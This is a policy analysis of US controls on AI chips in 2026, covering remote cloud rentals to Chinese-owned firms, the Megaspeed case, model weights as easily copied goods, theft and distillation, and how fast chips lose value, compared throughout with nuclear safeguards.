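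This definition fits a cloud company's own network better than it fits a customer who links separate sites. Suppose a developer rents 750 H100s from each of eight unrelated firms, 6,000 in total, and trains across them with DiLoCo. With the 1.5-fold penalty that Epoch AI estimates for eight sites, training would take about 73 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and two years to reach 10^26. BIS could argue that the developer's software has linked the sites. But each of the eight firms may be unaware of the others, and section 744.24 depends on knowledge.

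Inference is even easier to spread across many sites. By the earlier memory calculation, 750 H100s can hold 30 copies of a trillion-parameter model, and a company could serve its users from dozens of sites of that size.

The rule is less clear on how to count several customers at the same data centre. In the preamble, BIS refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from one data centre, their combined compute exceeds the threshold, but no single tenant comes close to it. Morrison Foerster list the threshold and the aggregation method among the main subjects on which companies should consider commenting.

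### Which customers the rule covers

The rule covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Export lawyers call the embargoed countries Country Group D:5, and they include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. In the invented rental described earlier, the tenant was Irish and its parent Chinese, so the rule covers the tenant wherever the servers are. This closes the loophole that the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act might have left open.

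The rule takes its test from an existing export control. Suppliers already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to companies with Chinese parents, including their offices in third countries, and guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated this in May. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old one. That is hard to dispute on grounds of consistency, because a Chinese company that could not buy 15,000 B200s for a data centre in Japan could still rent the same chips in the same building.

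However, a headquarters is easier to move than a reactor. A developer with Chinese founders, staff and investors could reorganise to put its ultimate parent in Singapore. Exporters must look into Chinese ownership and control, but the licence requirement, as BIS summarises it, depends on where the headquarters is. Officials could still treat a sham headquarters as evidence of evasion, but they would have to investigate companies one at a time.

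The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a customer. BIS reasons that they pose a smaller threat to national security. Even if that is true of the programs, chips are fungible, so the exemption can free them for other work. A Chinese social media company that runs its recommendations on 10,000 chips at home could move that work to rented chips abroad and use the freed chips to train a language model, while complying fully with the exemption. The operator would also struggle to confirm that the rented chips are making recommendations.

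### Existing contracts and five added countries

Many cloud firms had rented chips to Chinese customers for years, which was legal under the usual reading of the 2009 opinion. BIS gave firms above the threshold until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat works because operators need a steady supply of new chips and spare parts.

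In the two rentals Tan describes, INF Tech rents 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, about seven times the threshold if they are B200s, and Tencent rents 15,000 in Japan, 45 times the threshold. Providers of rentals that large would have to apply to BIS, which will decide case by case, unless the work qualifies for the recommender exemption.

Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. This requirement has no compute threshold. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, though Stan reports that they must file monthly reports to qualify. The exemption covers only the destination requirement,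 so an American cloud company can receive chips in Malaysia without this licence but still falls under section 744.24 if it rents too many of them to a Chinese customer.

The choice of countries is open to question. Four of the five are in the part of Asia where investigators have found the most evidence of diversion, and Chinese companies already rent chips there on a large scale. But Tencent's deal was in Japan, and smugglers can change routes faster than an agency can update its list. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises similar doubts about the selection and the cost of compliance.

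The same document tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on designers from restricted countries. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its unenforced control on model weights.

### What Megaspeed shows about scale

Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chips Nvidia struggled to count, became the best-known example of the problem in the weeks around the rule's release. The Associated Press reported that it sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips to China, which would have broken the existing controls. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a separate suspicion that it sold Chinese companies remote access. Such sales would have been legal in most cases until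 November 19.

The quantities are large on either account. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia at first failed to find in its audit had the capacity of 111,000 H100s, almost 150 times the new threshold. The Information, which published *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, has also put the Nvidia chip sales to China linked to a former Megaspeed executive at more than $7 billion.

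On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them goods under US export jurisdiction, but the listing does not disable the chips Megaspeed already has. A listing requires reasonable cause to believe that a company has acted, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

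The delay before the listing may be more informative about enforcement than the listing itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, recounts press reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The proposed listing reportedly stalled for months, even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed for it. If these reports are right, a company with billions of dollars of visible purchases stayed off the list despite strong suspicions. BIS would have to do better with tenants who rent a few hundred chips at a time and are less visible.

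### Objections and replies

Companies object first to lost business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises research by the firm SemiAnalysis, which counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. This figure overstates the permanent loss, since delayed contracts may still go ahead under a licence. It still supports the idea that Chinese customers had been renting well above the threshold, because smaller contracts would have had little reason to stop.

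A second complaint is that the rule is unfair to operators who thought they were following the law. In its May guidance, BIS told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using the chips they already had. Six months later, the rule gave some of them 90 days to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of older data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. If BIS held that some of those arrangements had always needed a licence, an operator applying now might draw attention to its past conduct.

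Supporters of the rule can answer that the rental market grew because physical exports were restricted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written before the rule, called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot get the chips themselves. A ban on sales that leaves rentals open mostly changes who owns the chips, which does little to justify the revenue that American chip companies lose.

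The doubts about enforcement are harder to answer. BIS depends on operators to investigate their own customers and on exporters to investigate the operators, and it has to apply a rule that others wrote. Defenders can point to the penalties. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export law, and that companies may end up on the Entity List. A government in Southeast Asia that hopes for more American data centres has good reason to take these warnings seriously. But such threats work best against conspicuous violations, and a tenant spread over eight ordinary data centres would be hard to notice.

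According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to adapt by training models at home and running them overseas. The rule covers rentals for both, but running models (inference) is easy to spread across small sites. If chips in China now run chatbots, moving the chatbots abroad would free those chips for training. The rule would then make training less convenient but reduce it by much less than the cancelled contracts suggest.

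BIS had not published an amendment by December 5, 2026. It accepts comments until January 19, 2027. Shipments already under way on November 19 have until December 21 to arrive.

### Two forecasts of the compute gap

The rule's effect on China depends on much more than its wording. Rhodium Group tried to estimate the effect by dividing the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

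In the first scenario, President Trump treats chips as something to bargain with. Chinese companies keep remote access but have to rent from the large American cloud companies. The US lead in compute peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then shrinks. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop chip smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales to China. The lead grows from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. If the US total is the same in both scenarios, Chinese firms would have about 40 percent less compute that year in the second scenario than in the first.

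By 2030 the outcome depends heavily on how quickly China can increase its own chip production:

| US lead in compute, 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, with rentals through US cloud firms | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives a larger lead in both columns, more than three times as large if Chinese production disappoints and less than twice as large if it succeeds. Opponents of tight controls, including Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, would object to comparing outcomes within a column. They argue that restrictions push China to build its own industry, while continued access would keep it dependent on American compute. If they are right, the realistic choice is between the top left and bottom right of the table, and the lead is 5 times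 in both.

That argument holds only if the controls would make a large difference to Chinese production, and there is reason to doubt that they would. Rhodium Group observes that Beijing is already trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant. Chinese manufacturers would probably expand with or without the controls, though they would have more customers at home if Chinese companies lost access to rented chips.

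Supporters of strict enforcement, including Anthropic, also care more about 2027 than 2030. They expect AI systems to take over much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and believe that a lead in the months when this happens could be decisive. They also say the United States can risk slowing its own most dangerous projects only if China is slowed as well. Huang's side regards AI's role in AI research as part of ordinary progress. On that view, a lead that peaks in 2027 and fades by 2030 matters much less. The two sides disagree about what a temporary lead in compute would achieve, which the compute figures don't measure.

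Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between the two scenarios is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. It also argues that both policies require an end to smuggling and unregulated rentals, since China has little reason to bargain for access it can get without permission. Section 744.24 would serve either policy because BIS reviews applications case by case, and so could license Chinese customers to rent from American cloud companies or shut them out.

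## Model weights as a product that can be copied

Controls on sold and rented chips restrict access to hardware. If a regulator cuts off a tenant the day after its training run ends, the tenant loses the chips but keeps the model weights it has downloaded. Nuclear plants make nothing that can be copied this way. An enrichment plant produces enriched uranium. A power reactor produces electricity, which customers use at once, and leaves some plutonium in its spent fuel. If someone steals a kilogram of uranium or plutonium, the owner has a kilogram less.

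### Size and copying

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second moves the file in a little over 13 minutes. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second takes about 37 hours.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced an even larger model, Kimi K3, which is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts it at 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take about 37 minutes to cross the 10-gigabit link.

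Copying uses up nothing, which changes how costs add up:

cost of n bombs = design + n × (fissile material + assembly)

cost of n copies of a model = training + n × copying

By the IAEA's measure, a tenth bomb needs as much as the first, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and 5,400 separative work units (SWU), while a tenth copy of the trillion-parameter model needs only another 13 minutes to transfer over the network. Running each copy also requires chips, and much of the disagreement about weights is over whether that requirement matters.

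Stocktaking also can't detect the theft of model weights by copying. Inspectors can discover that plutonium has been stolen because less remains than the records show, but copying a weights file leaves the original in place. Measuring that file, however precisely, doesn't reveal how many copies exist.

### Weapon designs as the nearest nuclear counterpart

One product of a nuclear weapons programme, the bomb design, is easy to copy. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a plutonium design that the laboratory considered credible. Decades later, the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold Libya the drawings of a warhead. Libya could not use them because it never got an enrichment plant working, and it surrendered them after giving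 up its programme in December 2003.

In AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn write that trained models are software, so people can copy them indefinitely, as they can knowledge. A defender of chip controls could accept this and still argue that, if weights are like bomb designs, governments can tolerate some leaks as long as they control the chips needed to run the weights.

That reply holds only if the chips remain the expensive part after a leak. Fissile material was the expensive part of the atomic bomb. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced it took more than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, while Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took about 4 percent. A state that stole the complete design in 1945 would have saved very little of the total cost.

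For models the proportions are nearly the reverse. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so the trillion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. The table assumes that an ordinary user gets through 10,000 tokens a day and an AI agent working around the clock 10 million, with chips at 40 percent utilisation:

| Task | H100s needed |
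|---|---|
| Train the model with 10^26 operations in 100 days | 29,000 |
| Run one copy | 16 |
| Serve 10 million users | 5,800 |
| Serve 100 million users | 58,000 |
| Run a million agents | 580,000 |

Memory determines how many chips one copy of the model needs. A terabyte of weights fills 13 H100s, so two standard eight-chip servers can hold it with a little room left for the conversations in progress. The larger figures are rough. They would be higher if utilization fell below 40 percent, as it often does when chips serve users. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed for training and serving but not the size of the file.

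The 16 chips that run a single copy could in principle serve more than 20,000 people at 10,000 tokens a day each, though fewer in practice. The same chips would need about 500 years to perform as many operations as the training run did. Serving the public takes far more computation. Google reported in October 2025 that its services were processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. If the average token used 50 billion parameters, that was 1.3 × 10^26 operations a month, more than the whole training run in the table.

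Whether weights are more like a weapon design or a finished weapon therefore depends on who has them. They are close to a finished weapon for a criminal group that wants to run one copy, because someone else has already paid for the training and a small company could buy or rent the 16 chips still needed. For a government that wants the model to do the work of a million officials, they are more like a design, because the chips to run it at that scale would cost more than the chips that trained it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent small-scale use, since even one crude weapon needs a full load of fissile material.

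### How far published models trail

The simplest way for a model to spread is for its developer to publish the weights. Once other people have downloaded them, the developer can't take them back, whereas a government can at least try to recover an exported machine.

Models with published weights trail the best closed models, whose weights are kept private, by estimates ranging from a few months to more than a year. The lag averaged about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For 2026 up to May, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on an index that combines many tests. The difference in scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for cyberattack and defence. In October 2026 the best open-weight model in that area, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven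 months earlier.

Other analysts find larger gaps. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the gap at 6 to 18 months throughout the field's history. All these figures exclude unreleased models that closed developers use internally, so open models are presumably further behind the strongest models that exist.

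How well Kimi K3 performs by comparison depends heavily on the rival chosen. By scaling01's count, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, but it beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

A lag of some months may matter a great deal in business or in a race between governments, but it offers less protection against somebody who only needs a model that is good enough. Such a person can use GLM-5.3 without stealing a model or evading an export control. In a test that Epoch AI published on October 29, 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

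### Theft and training on outputs

Theft would remove even this lag. The best-known losses so far have been leaks by people with access. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an early version of one of its models.

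Knowing of only two leaks is weak evidence that theft is rare, because a careful thief can copy the weights without the owner noticing anything missing. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, counted 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and concluded that no company could yet reliably withstand the most capable governments. Weights are also harder to lock away than plutonium, because a developer that wants to sell its model has to keep them on machines connected to customers.

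A rival can also get part of a model's ability without having its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. In January 2025, DeepSeek demonstrated this by training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. The smaller model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with large-scale reinforcement learning, that version solved 47 percent.

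Distillation can also happen without the consent of the stronger model's owner. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls, so it has an interest in the claim, although only Anthropic has the account records.

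Even if the count is right, an imitator still needs chips. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of the 10^13 tokens in the training example. The imitator must first train a capable model on ordinary data, as Alibaba had done in DeepSeek's demonstration. Distillation can make the later stages of training much cheaper, and it makes training compute a less reliable sign of what a model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation to stay under a compute threshold.

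A company that sells access to a model gives every customer outputs that could help them imitate it, whereas seeing a bomb work doesn't by itself help rivals build one.

### The US export control on weights

The US government tried to control weights directly. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 or more operations to the list of controlled goods, under a new classification, 4E091. Exporters would need a licence to send them anywhere in the world, and officials would normally refuse one. The main exception was for companies based in the United States and 18 friendly countries and territories, if they protected the weights well enough.

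BIS argued that weights are the part of a model worth guarding. The architecture is often public, or others can work it out, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of work. One successful diversion could give a terrorist organisation permanent use of all the model's capabilities, and it would then be hard to stop further copying. Developers also train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, but someone who has the weights can remove those safeguards more easily.

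BIS did not restrict remote use of the models, just as it had not restricted remote use of other software, so a foreign customer could still send questions and receive answers. 4E091 therefore did not restrict distillation.

The control extended to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Nuclear suppliers impose similar obligations, such as the US obligations on the plutonium from the Sydney reactor. But accountants can divide an obligation among kilograms of plutonium and keep the total right, whereas every new copy of a model's weights would have to carry the whole obligation, including copies that nobody had declared.

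Published weights were exempt. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open weights to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, reasonably assuming that nobody would steal a model when they could download a better one.

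Together, these exemptions would have made the control short-lived for any particular model. With open models four months behind, the control would have covered a new leading model for roughly four months, or ten on the less favourable estimates. A developer forbidden to send its weights to one company in Brazil could still have published them for anyone to download. Nuclear law has no comparable exemption for plutonium that its owner makes available to everyone.

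There was still a case for 4E091. Only a few companies could train closed models of that size, so BIS would have had far fewer owners to supervise than it has with chips. Keeping the best tools from attackers for some months could give software companies time to repair weaknesses. BIS also made security a condition of the easier route for sending weights abroad, which could have protected them against theft as well as unauthorised sales. The stronger objection is that the burden would have fallen on American developers that kept their weights closed, which already had strong commercial reasons to protect them, while developers that published theirs, including the Chinese companies closest behind, would have needed no licence.

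The control on model weights was never tested in practice. Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained it. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The remote-access rule of November 2026 deleted the weight control, 4E091. Morrison Foerster links the 2025 retreat to protests from industry and from US partners and allies about the rule as a whole. Since the rule also limited chip sales to most of the world, its withdrawal doesn't show that officials had rejected the case for controlling weights.

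The deletion of 4E091 removed one restriction on a Chinese-owned company that trains a model on rented chips in Virginia and downloads it in Shanghai, although other export rules may still apply. BIS had warned American cloud firms in 2025 that a foreign company's US subsidiary might train a model on their machines and then send the weights to its parent.

The government has another way to restrict models, at least while their developers keep the weights. In mid-2026, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the limits on June 30 after a review of national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The next day, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the models were expected to be reactivated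 for their users. Anthropic could switch the models off and on because customers reached them through its servers. Moonshot couldn't do that to downloaded copies of a model like Kimi K3, even if its government ordered it to.

### Inference and the value of controlling chips

Supporters of chip controls have a good answer to much of this. A rival that steals or downloads the best weights still needs chips to run them. Developers increasingly get better results by letting a model work longer on a problem, and companies want to run very large numbers of agents. Both require chips every time, so controlling chips would limit what a rival can do even after the model has spread.

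The figures support this at large scale. A million agents running the trillion-parameter model would need about 580,000 H100s, which is almost as much computing capacity as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's middle estimate. Longer reasoning also improves results. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, with a modest amount of compute, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much. A government short of chips would have to choose between fewer agents and less thorough ones, and the chips running them would be unavailable for training the next model.

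This makes compute look a little more like fissile material, since every additional agent needs its own share. But a chip can start another job when it finishes one, while a bomb uses up its material. The last twelve points on ARC-AGI were also very expensive, so a user who is content with 75 percent avoids most of the need for compute.

Inference is also the hardest computing to restrict, because it spreads easily across small sites and can run well on chips that are poor for training. The hardware needed for a given level of performance keeps shrinking too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics processor matched the performance of the best models within a year. A shortage of data-centre chips would therefore do little to stop someone from running a model as capable as last year's best on a home computer.

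The reply therefore holds for a large state that wants AI throughout its economy and armed forces, but it is weak for a small group with a narrow purpose. This is a problem for anyone who follows Hendrycks and colleagues in treating chips like enriched uranium, because they wanted to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. Denying uranium works particularly well against such actors because they can rarely produce their own, but chip controls constrain them least once a capable model is available to download.

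## How fast AI chips lose value

Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of material for decades because it stays dangerous that long. The common claim that AI chips are different because they become obsolete within a few years can refer to any of four lifetimes. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads its cost as an expense. Its economic life ends when it is no longer worth running. The strategic life of a stock of chips is how long it remains a meaningful share of the world's compute. In 2026 these four lifetimes differ widely, and people arguing about chip controls often use evidence about one to support a claim about another.

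### How long chips keep working

AI chips last longer than commonly thought. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google's cloud business retired its last P100s, an early Nvidia AI chip, in September 2026 after about nine years. Microsoft had retired the next model, the V100, a year earlier, after eight years. In both cases the chips still worked. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of its main programming software in August 2025, but owners can keep using the old versions.

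A much worse figure comes from Meta's training run for Llama 3. Faulty processors and their memory caused 220 of its 419 interruptions, or about 9 percent of the chips per year. Zeoli objects that Meta was counting interruptions rather than permanent failures, and that a restart fixes most memory errors. Replacements are a better measure. Operators of Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois, replaced 0.36 percent of its A100s (the H100's predecessor) and 0.82 percent of its H100s per year. The H100 figure is based on only two replaced cards, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent. Even if 9 percent of chips failed permanently every year, 62 percent would still be running after five years.

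A buyer of smuggled chips might do somewhat worse, since it can't return broken cards under warranty. It also has more reason than Google to keep old chips running.

### The dispute over write-off periods

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) explains the accounting with a $40,000 chip. If the owner expects the chip to last four years, it reports an expense of $10,000 a year. If it expects eight years, the annual expense falls to $5,000 and reported profits rise, though the chip and its price are the same.

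Large cloud companies commonly used to write off servers over three or four years and now use five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). The longer period raises their reported profits by lowering each year's depreciation. In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, called this kind of extension "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The companies' own choices partly supported his view. In early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half.

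Cooper is not persuaded that the estimates are unreasonable. Accounting rules define useful life as the period a particular company expects to use the equipment, so two companies with different replacement plans can correctly report different useful lives for the same chip. A company that overestimates useful life also has to correct its accounts eventually. Amazon, for example, recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

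The argument continued in November 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal replies that a chip can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment didn't earn enough. Zeoli accepts the six-year life but objects to spreading the cost evenly over it. He calculates that an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, would earn about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two years.

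How quickly American cloud companies write off their chips matters to shareholders but is of little use to export-control officials. Amazon retires a server when it can buy a better one, but a company that can't legally buy the replacement will keep the old server. Write-off periods therefore probably understate how long a diverted chip stays in use.

### What old chips earn

Rents are better evidence of economic life, because they show what somebody will pay to use an old chip today. Zeoli gives these figures for the H100, some of them from SemiAnalysis:

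| Date | Rent per H100 per hour | Type of rental |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8 | Not specified |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |

Spot rentals are short and usually cost more than long contracts, so price trends for the two should be tracked separately. Spot rents fell by almost a quarter between early 2025 and September 2026. One-year rents rose 38 percent in the five months to March 2026, even as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers and most observers expected older chips to get cheaper.

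SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand, especially from AI agents, while expensive memory was limiting the supply of new servers. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals, so it sees real transactions but benefits from a busy market. Other evidence is consistent with its account. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* checked price lists in October 2026 and found increases at several providers. Amazon was charging $6.88 an hour for an H100 on demand.

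Resale prices are harder to establish. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found single H100s offered at $25,000 to $35,000 in July. These are asking prices, collected by a company that rents out chips, and they don't show what used cards sell for. Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that its prices swing with shortages and gluts.

The A100 has the longest price record. Amazon first rented it out at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it rents for between $1.02 and $1.58, an average fall of about 18 percent a year. Power and space cost about $0.40 an hour. If rents kept falling at 18 percent a year, they would reach that cost in roughly five to seven years, when the chip would be eleven to thirteen years old. Few owners will wait that long, because a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity earns more by giving it to newer chips, which do more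 work per watt. Still, the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029.

Scarcity has therefore weakened the claim that chips lose their value within about three years. The claim was reasonable given H100 rents up to the autumn of 2025, and it could become reasonable again if supply catches up with demand. For now, old chips are still worth having and smuggling. But high rents don't mean that the owner of an old chip is keeping up with others, because the demand that supports old chips' prices is also driving purchases of enormous numbers of new ones.

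### A holder's share of world compute

You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose the world's total capacity grows at that rate, and a buyer who holds 10 percent of it stops buying:

share after t years = starting share / (annual growth)^t

The buyer's share falls from 10 percent to 4 percent after one year, 1.6 percent after two and 0.64 percent after three. It halves about every nine months, even though every chip works as well as before. To stay at 10 percent, the buyer would have to add one and a half times its existing stock in the first year.

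The calculation applies the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly chip sales to the total stock, which is what determines a buyer's share. The two growth rates converge if sales keep growing steadily, but they can differ for years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and each year after, the stock grows about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, and the idle buyer's share falls to 3.8, 1.5 and then 0.58 percent, so the simplification makes little difference here. The formula also ignores chips that break or are retired, but these matter little while most of the world's stock is so new.

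The growth rate is the larger uncertainty. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI, however, sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

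| Annual growth of world capacity | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 2.5-fold | 4% | 1.6% | 0.64% |
| 3.3-fold | 3.0% | 0.92% | 0.28% |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the share falls by seven-eighths in three years. Li found 4.6-fold growth in a year for running AI agents, which would cut the share of a buyer who stopped buying from 10 percent to 2.2 percent in the first year.

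Shipments of new AI chips show how fast existing ones lose value. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is about equal to China's entire stock at the end of 2025, according to the figures behind Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

### Plutonium, reactors and tritium

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so it loses 0.14 percent of its mass to decay in fifty years, or about 11 grams from a significant quantity of 8 kilograms. The plutonium core of a warhead ages faster than this figure suggests, because decay leaves helium and other impurities in the metal. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, still concluded in 2006 that most types of American core would last at least 100 years. In 2019 it was more cautious and urged the government to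 resume making cores.

Reactors also last a long time. American regulators first license them for 40 years and have extended some licences to 80. A country that imports a reactor needs fuel and parts throughout that time, which is one reason nuclear cooperation agreements run for decades. But if a delivery is late, the reactor's share of the world's nuclear capacity shrinks little in the meantime.

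Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, behaves more like chips than other nuclear materials do, because it has a half-life of about 12 years. Most modern warheads use a few grams of it, mixed with deuterium, another form of hydrogen. During the explosion the mixture fuses and releases neutrons, which split far more of the plutonium than the chain reaction would alone. If the decayed tritium isn't replaced, the yield drops, and the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon may become too weak to ignite the second.

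Nuclear weapons, like AI chips, require their owners to keep getting new supplies. Tritium decays, so a nuclear-armed state has to replace about 5.5 percent of its stock every year. The United States stopped making tritium in 1988 and relied for years on its reserves and on tritium from dismantled warheads. It later began making more by irradiating lithium rods in a civilian power reactor in Tennessee.

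The lifetimes can be compared by what is left after three years:

| What is measured | Assumption | Left after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | Half-life of 24,000 years | 99.99% |
| H100s in working order | 0.82% replaced a year | 98% |
| Tritium | Half-life of 12.3 years | 84% |
| Rent of an A100 | Falls 18% a year | 55% |
| Book value of a server | Six-year write-off in equal parts | 50% |
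| Idle holder's share of compute | World capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | 6.4% |

Chips physically deteriorate more slowly than tritium, but the share of world compute held by an owner who buys no more chips shrinks far faster than tritium decays. That share falls only because others keep buying, whereas tritium decays regardless of what other countries do. If the AI boom ended and the world stopped adding chips, the owner's share would stop falling immediately.

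### What happens to diverted chips

Fast growth in the world's compute helps governments that control chips in one respect, because smuggled chips matter less over time, unlike plutonium that escapes control. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3 percent of the world's compute. If smuggling had stopped then, those chips would make up about 1.2 percent at the end of 2026 and 0.5 percent a year later.

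Buyers also have to keep buying new chips. Sellers can change their terms or refuse the next order, and a refusal takes effect within months, even if no one recovers the chips already sold. A nuclear supplier has less leverage over a customer that already has a large stock of plutonium. The nuclear comparison hides this advantage of chip controls. A leaky control can still work if it is tightened, because most of the compute that will matter in three years doesn't exist yet.

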